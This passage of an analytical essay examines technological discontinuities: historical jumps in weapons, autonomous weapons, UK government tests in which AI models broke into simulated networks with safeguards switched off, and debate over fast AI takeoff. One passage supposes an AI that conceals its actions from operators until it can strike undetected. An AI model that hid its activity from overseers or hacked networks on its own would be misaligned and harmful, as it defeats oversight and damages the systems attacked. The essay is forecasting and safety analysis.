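| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing, for a weapon | 500 | 35 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | 2.7 |

Three of the ten were weapons: the Paris Gun, the atomic bombs and the R-7. The aircraft of 1919 was a modified bomber that carried no bombs. Five more events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, including the warship HMS *Warrior* and the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft that set an airspeed record in 1956. The German V-2 rocket was 120 years ahead of the trend in altitude, but the researchers did not count its jump as robust, partly because the Paris Gun had so recently disrupted that trend.

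Measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, the Pyramid of Djoser was a bigger jump than the atomic bomb. The tallest known structures had grown only from 5 to 13 metres over several thousand years, so a 62.5-metre pyramid was thousands of years ahead of the trend. The ranking in the last column is very different, with the bomb's increase about 30 times the next largest. Someone who has to defend a city needs to know how much stronger the new weapon is, and the number of years is a poor guide to that because it depends so much on how slowly the field was moving before.

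In fast-moving fields, this method has the opposite problem and can leave out large jumps. The first full hydrogen bomb beat the previous record by a larger factor than the R-7 did, but it was less than ten years ahead of its field's steep trend, which is too little to count under this method.

### How the assumed trend changes the answer

The researchers had to choose a shape for each earlier trend, and that choice can matter more than the data. The next table applies both of their usual shapes to their figures.

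| Event | Jump on a straight line (years) | Jump on exponential growth (years) | Shape the researchers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* (tonnage) | 1,790 | 416 | Exponential |
| Transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | 101 | Straight line |
| Atomic bombs, 1945 | 3.8 million | 6,800 | Exponential |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | 524 | 28 | Straight line |

If earlier progress is assumed to be exponential, the 1919 flight barely counts as a large jump and the R-7 doesn't come close. The trend before the R-7 is also very short, running from an aircraft that crossed the Atlantic at 138 knots in 1937 to one that crossed at 288 knots in 1945. If crossing speeds had kept doubling about every eight years, aircraft would have reached 10,000 knots in the mid-1980s.

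Later aircraft support using a straight line. Concorde crossed at 1,035 knots in 1974. The straight line would have predicted about 800 knots for that year, and exponential growth about 3,500. The missile's speed is also uncertain, but AI Impacts thinks it averaged at least 5,000 knots and more likely 10,000. A missile much slower than 5,000 knots would have fallen into the sea. Even at that speed, it would have been about 250 years ahead of the straight line.

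The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship that Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed to be several times the size of any before it, was harder to assess because the researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships. They compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. This was a reasonable substitute, because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the world's largest ship was only about 4 percent bigger than the navy's largest.

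However, the navy's ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and a hyperbola fitted them better than exponential growth did. A hyperbola speeds up so much that it reaches infinity on a definite date. For example, a quantity that doubles in 100 years, then in 50, then in 25 and so on becomes infinite after 200 years. Against the navy's hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size, and the navy's own eleven jumps in tonnage and six in displacement no longer count as jumps.

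Grace objected that the hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, only about a decade after the *Great Eastern*, so a ship of any size launched at that time would have been at most about a decade ahead of the curve. The curve was also a poor forecast. By her account, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship that was larger by many measures. The hyperbola removes the jump only by predicting ships that nobody could build, which is a good reason to keep an estimate closer to the 400-year figure.

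The atomic bomb can't be made to fit a smooth trend in a similar way. Early explosives all had factors of roughly 1 to 3, and AI Impacts found no sign of a steeper trend that might have led to the bomb's 4,500.

### Jumps in features and jumps in value

The choice of measure matters as well. The researchers sorted the trends by how closely each one matched what people wanted from the technology:

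| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Large jumps were common in single features but absent from measures of how well a product does its main job. This may be partly because builders can push one feature very far by giving up others, as the Germans did with the Paris Gun. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cables.

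Explosive power relative to weight is a feature in this sense. Cost is closer to a measure of overall value, and AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost. The group thinks this comparison is important because some plausible theories of gradual progress predict smooth improvement in cost much more strongly than in power per kilogram.

The evidence on cost is weak, though. The researchers had no long record of explosives prices, so they could not have measured any jump in cost. Only three of the 38 trends were for value after costs. None of the three showed a jump, but they were also the hardest to measure. The results suggest that a weapon can improve suddenly in one feature without being better value for money, as was probably true of the early atomic bombs.

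### How common such weapons are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a large robust jump. The researchers were looking for jumps when they chose the trends, so this share can't be applied to technologies in general. They say their cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps and describe their result as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. They had not examined, or had not finished examining, around fifty other suggestions.

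Much of the data is also unreliable, including the altitude record that preceded the Paris Gun. Grace would not be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost one or two events after corrections, but more than three would surprise her.

Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) avoids most of the selection problem because its 50 technologies come from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere read briefly about each technology and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies. Three of those 12 were in nuclear technology, rockets and radar, which all had major military uses.

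Sempere's method was quick and relied on his own judgement. He guessed that closer study would confirm about a third of the big jumps as large and robust, which would leave four of the 50 technologies. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already examined eight of the 50. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly big, and the group had found jumps in three of the seven, all large and robust. That share is close to his guess, but seven cases provide only a weak check.

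Neither count measures how many weapons had no weak early version. Sempere included radar because it advanced quickly during the Second World War, even though it improved over several versions. Of the three weapons on AI Impacts' list, only the atomic bomb had no weaker version before it.

The method can also miss a weapon that has no predecessor. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) excludes cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time. The exclusion is sensible, because otherwise every new product would count as an infinite jump. But if a weapon did something no earlier weapon did, there would be no earlier trend to compare it with. The atomic bomb qualified only because people had been making explosives for a thousand years, which provided such a trend.

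The sample also includes only about six trends that measure weapons directly: the power and the cost of explosives, the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic, two measures of warship size and the firing rate of guns. Two of the six contain large robust jumps, which is too few to give a rate. Still, of the ten events with large robust jumps in the whole sample, only the atomic bomb multiplied the old record by more than 100. Because the search favoured sudden advances, someone would probably have suggested other weapons if they had arrived thousands of times stronger than their predecessors.

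One commenter on Sempere's essay argued that what matters is whether a change is sudden for the people who have to respond to it, not whether progress follows a smooth curve. The commenter's example was large ships, whose development would not have looked continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere answered that radar was sudden in this sense, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. The objection is strong for weapons, because a rival that has not followed a technology's development encounters only the finished version.

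Other researchers disagree about whether jumps in performance exist at all. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) concluded that no known results demonstrated statistically reliable jumps. It relied on studies showing that technologies improve exponentially over the long term, but a long-term average can easily hide a jump, and a 2,400-fold jump is obvious without a statistical test.

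Much better data on ordinary products became available in October 2026. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For 29 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips, they tracked the level reached by the best 1 percent of each year's products. They counted an advance whenever this level exceeded the previous best by more than about 26 percent. Of the resulting bursts of progress, 77.8 percent lasted a single year. When they followed an advance for three years, the first year supplied on average 79 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

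So even ordinary commercial progress often comes in steps, although they are tiny compared with the atomic bomb's. The catalogues record when a component went on sale, and a company may have improved it gradually in the laboratory before that. M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast the next advance in 204 capabilities. Adding information about competing manufacturers and the range of products on sale did not make the forecasts better than those based only on past advances.

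Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses AI Impacts' work to argue that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are already working hard to improve results. Progress in such fields depends on many separate problems, so a breakthrough on one often adds little to overall progress. If a job has ten stages of equal length and one becomes instant, the job takes only 10 percent less time. The paper adds that a big enough change of approach could replace the old problems with new ones, making past rates of progress a poor guide. Fission did this to explosives by replacing their source of energy.

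### Korzekwa's four patterns

After several years of work on these cases, Korzekwa looked for regularities in how major technologies arrive. In 2022 he proposed four:

- The first version almost always has very little practical value.
- Improvement then speeds up.
- Less famous advances usually come shortly before the famous one.
- Experts still disagree about what will work until someone makes it work.

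The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. Doctors lost their first penicillin patient because the early purification equipment yielded too little of the drug. Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors who need to reach a new goal sacrifice everything that doesn't help them reach it, and they learn from a crude version how to build a better one. He considers the atomic bomb the clearest exception.

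The atomic bomb fits Korzekwa's second pattern very well. In less than ten years, American nuclear weapons went from bulky bombs of about 25 kilotons to artillery shells of 15 kilotons and hydrogen bombs of many megatons. The speed of Atlantic crossings also improved faster with each new kind of vehicle. Average speed took roughly 300 years to double under sail and about 50 under steam, while aircraft doubled it twice in less than 40 years. Korzekwa's counterexample is computer hardware, which improved at a remarkably steady rate even when the underlying technology changed.

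Grace found some support for this pattern across the 38 trends. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of them, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The airspeed record, for example, rose by 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 a year afterwards. She warned that she had not checked the numbers carefully. If the pattern holds, a rival that sees a weak first version of a weapon has less time to respond than the technology's earlier progress would suggest.

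The other two patterns would give rivals less help. Korzekwa mentions that a notable improvement in chemical explosives came a few years before the atomic bomb, but that improvement did not indicate what fission could do. Expert disagreement is also a poor warning, because experts disagree about ideas that never work too. Disagreement can also delay development. Korzekwa blames scepticism and misunderstanding for most of a ten-year delay in developing penicillin.

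He did not test the patterns statistically. Most of his examples had started out as candidates for sudden jumps, and he favoured technologies whose progress was easy to measure. He estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. If the four are independent and equally reliable, that implies each has about an 84 percent chance of being broadly right. He expected new evidence to lead him to apply the patterns to a narrower range of technologies.

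## Autonomous weapons and AI hacking up to December 2026

AI Impacts' 38 trends include neither autonomous weapons nor AI hacking, and the two have developed very differently. Engineers have automated step by step the process of finding and hitting a target since the 1940s. One AI model failed every attempt at a British government hacking test in 2026, and its successor succeeded in every attempt it finished.

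### Weapons that aim themselves

In an attack, a person or machine must find a target, decide to fire at it and steer the weapon. Engineers automated steering first. In 1943 German submarines and Allied aircraft began using torpedoes that followed the noise of a vessel's propellers. A crew still chose the target and launched the torpedo.

The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, defends ships against missiles that may leave the crew only seconds to react. Once the crew has switched on its automatic mode, the gun searches for incoming objects, selects threats by their speed and course, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without further human input. It can fire at the wrong target. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. A nearby frigate's Phalanx fired at the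 cloud, and several rounds hit the battleship.

Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, extended automatic target selection to areas far from the launcher. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. Before launch, its operators choose the area and the kinds of radar to attack. The Harpy then searches for a matching signal and dives on the source without further input from an operator. The later Israeli Harop added a camera so that an operator could choose the target and call off an attack.

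In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had attacked retreating troops in Libya the year before. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". It did not establish that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in that mode, or that one had killed anybody, though many news outlets took the report as describing the first time a machine had hunted people on its own. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the Kargu-2 could not attack until an operator pressed a button.

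The self-steering drones in Ukraine automate less than the Phalanx does. A pilot flies the drone by its camera, finds a target and marks it. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming, hills or trees often cut the radio link.

| Weapon | In use from | What people do | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | 1943 | Find and choose the target, fire | Steers |
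| Phalanx | 1980 | Switch on automatic mode | Finds, selects, fires, checks the result |
| Harpy | About 1990 | Choose an area and types of radar | Finds, selects, steers |
| Kargu-2 | 2020 | Choose the target, in the maker's account | Steers; could also attack without a data link, in the UN panel's account |
| Ukrainian drones with final guidance | 2023–2024 | Find and choose the target, fly most of the way | Steers the last stretch |

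Progress since 1980 has mostly been in where autonomous weapons can work, and the table shows no steady rise in how much the machine does. Over open sea, almost anything flying fast towards a ship is a threat, and a working radar reveals its position and type. A truck under trees is harder to find and identify, and it may be a decoy or belong to the drone's own side.

Even this limited help seems to make drones much more effective. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that self-guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so an attack needed only one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The gain may be smaller. A month earlier, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London had found that 20–40 percent of ordinary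 Ukrainian attack drones reached their targets. From that starting point, self-guidance would multiply the hit rate by roughly two to four.

Self-guided drones were still rare. By Bondar's count, about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance. In 2025 the Pentagon paid for another 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, enough for less than one percent of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy that year, though other companies supplied guidance too.

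Autonomy could still change a battle abruptly if software could reliably find and choose targets. As long as every drone needs its own pilot, the number of pilots limits how many drones can attack at once. Software that guides a drone over the last stretch of its flight eases that limit only slightly, but reliable target selection would remove it. An army is unlikely to release hundreds of such drones near its own troops if one in ten picks the wrong vehicle, so reliability could improve for years before commanders were willing to launch more of them.

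### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking ability partly with "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with weak defences. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms.

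AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for the hardest, whose designers strengthened its security and did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

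AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
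- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no passwords or other credentials.

The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to get through but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

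A model that succeeds in all twelve attempts may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. But if AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol roughly as many attempts, the difference between the two models is far too large to be due to chance.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Suppose an attack has 50 steps, each with the same chance of success, and any failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is then the chance per step raised to the 50th power. The last column shows the average number of steps completed before the first failure.

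| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 95% | 8% | 18 |
| 99% | 60% | 39 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 49 |

A tester who recorded only complete attacks would see almost nothing while reliability rose from 90 to 95 percent, then a sharp increase as it rose to 99 percent. The average number of steps would have given earlier warning, since it doubles between the first two rows.

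Real attackers can also try again, which makes the change steeper. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time, notices its failures and gets one independent second try will pass 99 percent of the steps. With a third try, it will pass 99.9 percent. The chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 0.5 percent with one try per step to 60 percent with two and 95 percent with three, even though the model is no better on any single try. In practice a second try often fails for the same reason as the first, so the benefit would be smaller. But a modest improvement in noticing and correcting mistakes could still turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

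Researchers had argued over the same arithmetic a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks at which small language models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and thought nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the sudden gains claimed in one large collection of tests were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores. Under such a score, a sum with four of its five digits right earns nothing, the same as a wild guess. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the same models improved smoothly with size.

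Wei answered that people who ask a model to add numbers want the right answer and have little use for a close one. His paper had noted that models' underlying predictions could improve smoothly while their scores stayed flat. A measure that tracks this gradual improvement is better for forecasting, though an all-or-nothing score is often closer to what users care about. A company whose network survives an attack cares mainly that the attack failed, but knowing that the attacker completed 39 of 50 steps can help it judge how far the next one might get.

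### Partial progress

AISI publishes the average number of steps that models complete on The Last Ones, which allows a rough test of this explanation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds figures from the summer for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and the leading American models. The last column of the table shows how many complete attacks the average would imply if all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt.

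| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Complete attacks implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Leading American models, summer | 28.5 | 6 or 7 | 8.0 |

The average rose by about six steps twice within roughly half a year, which is fast but far from a jump from no steps to all of them. Models consistently completed fewer full attacks than they would have if every step were equally hard, probably because some steps are much harder than others and models get stuck at them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such a stall came from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty sustaining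 a long plan. In either case, a model that gets past one hard step may quickly complete several easier ones after it, so even the average can rise suddenly.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study using a different set of simulated networks, also found that AI models struggled with long chains of steps, though they could already complete a fair share of separate tasks. Their results varied widely from one run to the next. The study concluded that AI systems were far from reliable at carrying out an attack from start to finish, but the Astra models' record on Zero Energy has since made that conclusion out of date.

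GPT-5.6 Sol was good at hacking by the standards of July. It nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges (15 percent) and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86 (38 percent), a very large gain for one new model. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero to 100 percent between the same two models. Because the two tests differ in content, comparing them cannot show exactly how much of that rise came from real improvement and how much from all-or-nothing scoring, but it suggests that both contributed.

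Limits on time and money can create the same effect. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing or different instructions. GPT-6 Astra cost about 2.6 times as much per success as GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed 2.6 times as much as GPT-6 Astra, or about $1,100, it would have failed repeatedly on any smaller budget. The true figure is unknown, and the model may have been unable to finish on any budget. Cost is useful for tracking progress because it keeps falling after the success rate has reached its maximum.

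### The length of tasks

AISI's longest series of measurements uses shorter, separate hacking tasks, ranked by how long they take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes, for example.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At that rate the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. The February estimate did not depend on one exceptional result, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar acceleration with its own tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities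 are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm's doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above even the faster trend. AISI later called their results some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing, but said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new, faster trend.

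The tests could not settle the matter because they had few tasks left that were hard enough for the models. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Few human experts had attempted these six tasks, so their lengths are rough estimates too.

If Mythos Preview could handle tasks of up to eight hours, it was roughly 17 months ahead of the trend. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could handle 16-minute tasks. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that length would have grown to about 40 minutes by April 2026, and eight hours is about twelve times longer. This estimate is too high in one respect, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacker of its day, but Mythos Preview might have managed tasks much longer than eight hours, which would make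 the estimate too low.

AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years, so it would not have counted one of 17 months. To be ten years ahead of a trend that doubles every 4.7 months, a model would have to improve nearly 50 million-fold, from completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes to completing tasks that take about 1,500 years. In a field moving this fast, a jump far too small for AI Impacts' list can still use up most of the time defenders thought they had.

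AISI's data therefore show steady exponential growth that sped up, followed by a real jump of uncertain size in April 2026. Hacking ability had been developing in weaker models before that jump. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of them. The earlier, weaker models were public, unlike the stages of the Manhattan Project, and were useful for finding flaws in software before an attacker did.

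### What defenders have seen

AISI knew about the trend but still did not forecast it accurately. According to Thesis9, it raised its predictions repeatedly during 2026, yet AI beat the Zero Energy range the first time the institute used it. Afterwards, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped with the range, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

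OpenAI's rating for hacking ability also rose in a single step, from "High" for GPT-5.6 Sol to "Critical", the top level, for both Astra models. OpenAI reserves this level for models that can, without human help, either create working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its test supports the rating. However, a model just below the threshold may be only slightly less dangerous than one just above it.

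The effect outside the laboratory had so far been less abrupt. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that vendors were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, expected such a rise within months. He thought the danger came more from old flaws, which attackers could now find on a huge scale, than from new methods of attack.

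Sceptics had made a similar point about Mythos Preview in the spring. According to Epoch AI, a research group, they noted that GPT-5.5 matched it on many hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is weak reassurance about later models, because the companies controlled access to both models and could block or ban users who misused them.

Such controls do not work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In the summer AISI found that the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned that this gap might not hold for the abilities that appeared in April. Kimi K3, whose makers had announced plans to release it for download, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, a few months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

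## Whether advanced AI would arrive as a finished weapon

AI models got better at hacking for several years before one could break into a well-defended network, and most of the weaker models were open for anyone to try. Some researchers expect a far more abrupt change once AI systems can do AI research themselves. A system that designs a better successor might produce one that is also better at designing successors, and the cycle could then move too fast for the people who started it to keep up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that such a system could kill everyone, compares this process to a nuclear pile passing its critical point.

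### One pile and the history of weapons

A pile of uranium does very little until its multiplication factor passes 1, after which the reaction can grow faster than anyone can respond. In Yudkowsky's analogy, people could improve AI for years while each improvement leads, on average, to less than one further improvement by the AI itself. If that average rose above 1, the improvements would multiply without human help. He stresses that a pile behaves very differently at a factor of 0.999 than at 1.001.

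The suddenness of the change would depend on the length of each round. At a factor of 1.001, a process needs 693 rounds to double. In a bomb, where a round lasts no more than about ten nanoseconds, doubling takes less than a hundred-thousandth of a second. If each round of AI improvement takes a month, because someone has to train and test a new system, doubling takes 58 years. At a factor of 2, monthly rounds would produce a thousandfold increase in ten months. AI would therefore run away suddenly only if it passed the threshold by a wide margin or if the rounds became very short.

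In January 2015, Grace replied to this analogy by distinguishing the behaviour of a single pile from the progress of explosives. She saw no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. She worried that people would half remember that AI resembles nuclear weapons and that nuclear weapons arrived abruptly, and wrongly conclude that AI will arrive abruptly too.

Her reply removes the Manhattan Project as evidence for a sudden arrival of AI, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on it. His argument requires only that one AI project behave like one pile. But a pile can be kept from running away. Fermi's pile passed the threshold at about half a watt, because he had measured its approach step by step and could push a control rod back in. Nobody can yet calculate in the same way when an AI system would begin to sustain its own improvement.

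### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Christiano expects slightly weaker systems to come first and to matter a great deal. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he predicted that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, so even his "slow" scenario has the world economy growing several times faster than it ever has. He reasons that if a very powerful AI would be very valuable, someone will already have built a somewhat weaker one for less money and put it to work.

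In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point and then argued with Christiano directly. He expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. He granted that every invention has a precursor, but denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. He pointed out that a pile almost sustained a chain reaction an hour before the first one that did. He also noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower, and that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's machinery but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon.

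One of his examples applies directly to weapons. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything. Its behaviour then changes suddenly, even if its ability to hide improved gradually, and its operators see no small attack before the large one.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution did not select chimpanzees or early humans for building spaceships, so that ability could appear suddenly as a side effect. He argued that AI companies select directly for usefulness, which should make it grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can bring competence in many fields at once. Human evolution is a single case that both men can explain, so it is weak evidence for either view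 over the other.

They were closer on self-improvement than their tone suggests. Christiano imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after another six months, then after three, and so on. Those intervals add up to twelve months, so on paper research becomes infinitely fast within a year. The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table starts from a first doubling of six months:

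| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 1 year | 9 hours |
| 10% shorter | 3.3 years | 2.3 months |
| The same | 5 years | 6 months |
| 10% longer | 8 years | 14 months |
| Twice as long | 511 years | 256 years |

This process also has a threshold, where each doubling takes as long as the last. If the process were close to that threshold, observers would struggle to tell which side it was on. The first three doublings take 16 months if each is 10 percent shorter than the last and 20 months if each is 10 percent longer, although growth eventually runs away in the first case and slows down in the second.

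In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2021) discussed how often a small group with one good idea overturns a field. Christiano thought it rare, because valuable inventions usually take a lot of work and large rewards attract many competitors. He thought the Wright brothers could get ahead with a secret only because the aircraft industry was tiny and their invention was worth almost nothing at first. Yudkowsky agreed that most things take a lot of work, but thought that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough and that research teams often gain little from growing past about 50.

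In the comments, Christiano rejected the critical-point model. He argued that if a system slightly cleverer than you would need 20 years to improve itself beyond recognition, you would probably need about 20 years too. He thought even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could improve itself that much after five person-years of engineering, though it might need billions of years on hardware that never broke down. Another participant found this claim wild. If Christiano is right, intelligence has no critical mass, and the time to take-off gets shorter as systems improve.

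Some of their forecasts can now be checked. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected coding models to improve in jumps. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026. That is more than ten doublings in about four years, and companies sold all the models involved. This record fits Christiano's expectation of useful intermediate forms, while the leap in hacking ability in April 2026 was the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected. Neither shows what would happen once AI research no longer needed people.

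### What a careful observer could have inferred before 1900

Even if trends in explosives gave no hint of the atomic bomb, other evidence might have. The dialogue *Uncontrollable Super-Powerful Explosives*, posted on LessWrong, explores this through two late nineteenth-century researchers who know nothing of nuclear physics. In a short version set in 1870, a "gradualist" expects explosives to keep improving slowly, since many people are working on them in many ways. A "catastrophist" replies that the sun must contain an unknown and much stronger source of energy, because the physicist Lord Kelvin had calculated that gravity could keep it shining for only a few million years, and the Earth seemed far older. The catastrophist argues that it would be a strange coincidence if people learned to release that energy and it was only about as strong as dynamite. The gradualist accepts the logic but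 doubts Kelvin's calculation.

The dialogue makes the catastrophist's case look stronger than it was. According to the personal website Pseudopodium (2022), Kelvin thought the sun was most probably 100 million years old and allowed for up to 300 million. He later cut his estimate of the Earth's age to about 20 million years, and fossil experts scrambled to fit their evidence to his figures. On the other side, Charles Darwin had estimated that rivers and sea took about 300 million years to wear down a single district of southern England, though he later withdrew the figure.

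A rough calculation shows how much depended on this dispute. By modern measurements, the sun gives off about 6,000 joules a year for each kilogram of its mass.

| Energy source | Energy per kilogram (megajoules) | How long it could power the sun |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | 4.6 | 760 years |
| Hydrogen burning in oxygen | 16 | 2,600 years |
| The sun shrinking under its own gravity | About 190,000 | About 30 million years |
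| Unknown source, if the sun is 300 million years old | At least 1.8 million | 300 million years |

Chemical reactions clearly could not power the Sun. Gravity could if Kelvin was right about the ages of the Sun and Earth, but it is useless to a weapon maker because it yields that much energy only in an object the size of a star. Decades before anyone discovered fission, someone who trusted the geologists instead could have correctly inferred a source with about 400,000 times the energy of TNT, weight for weight.

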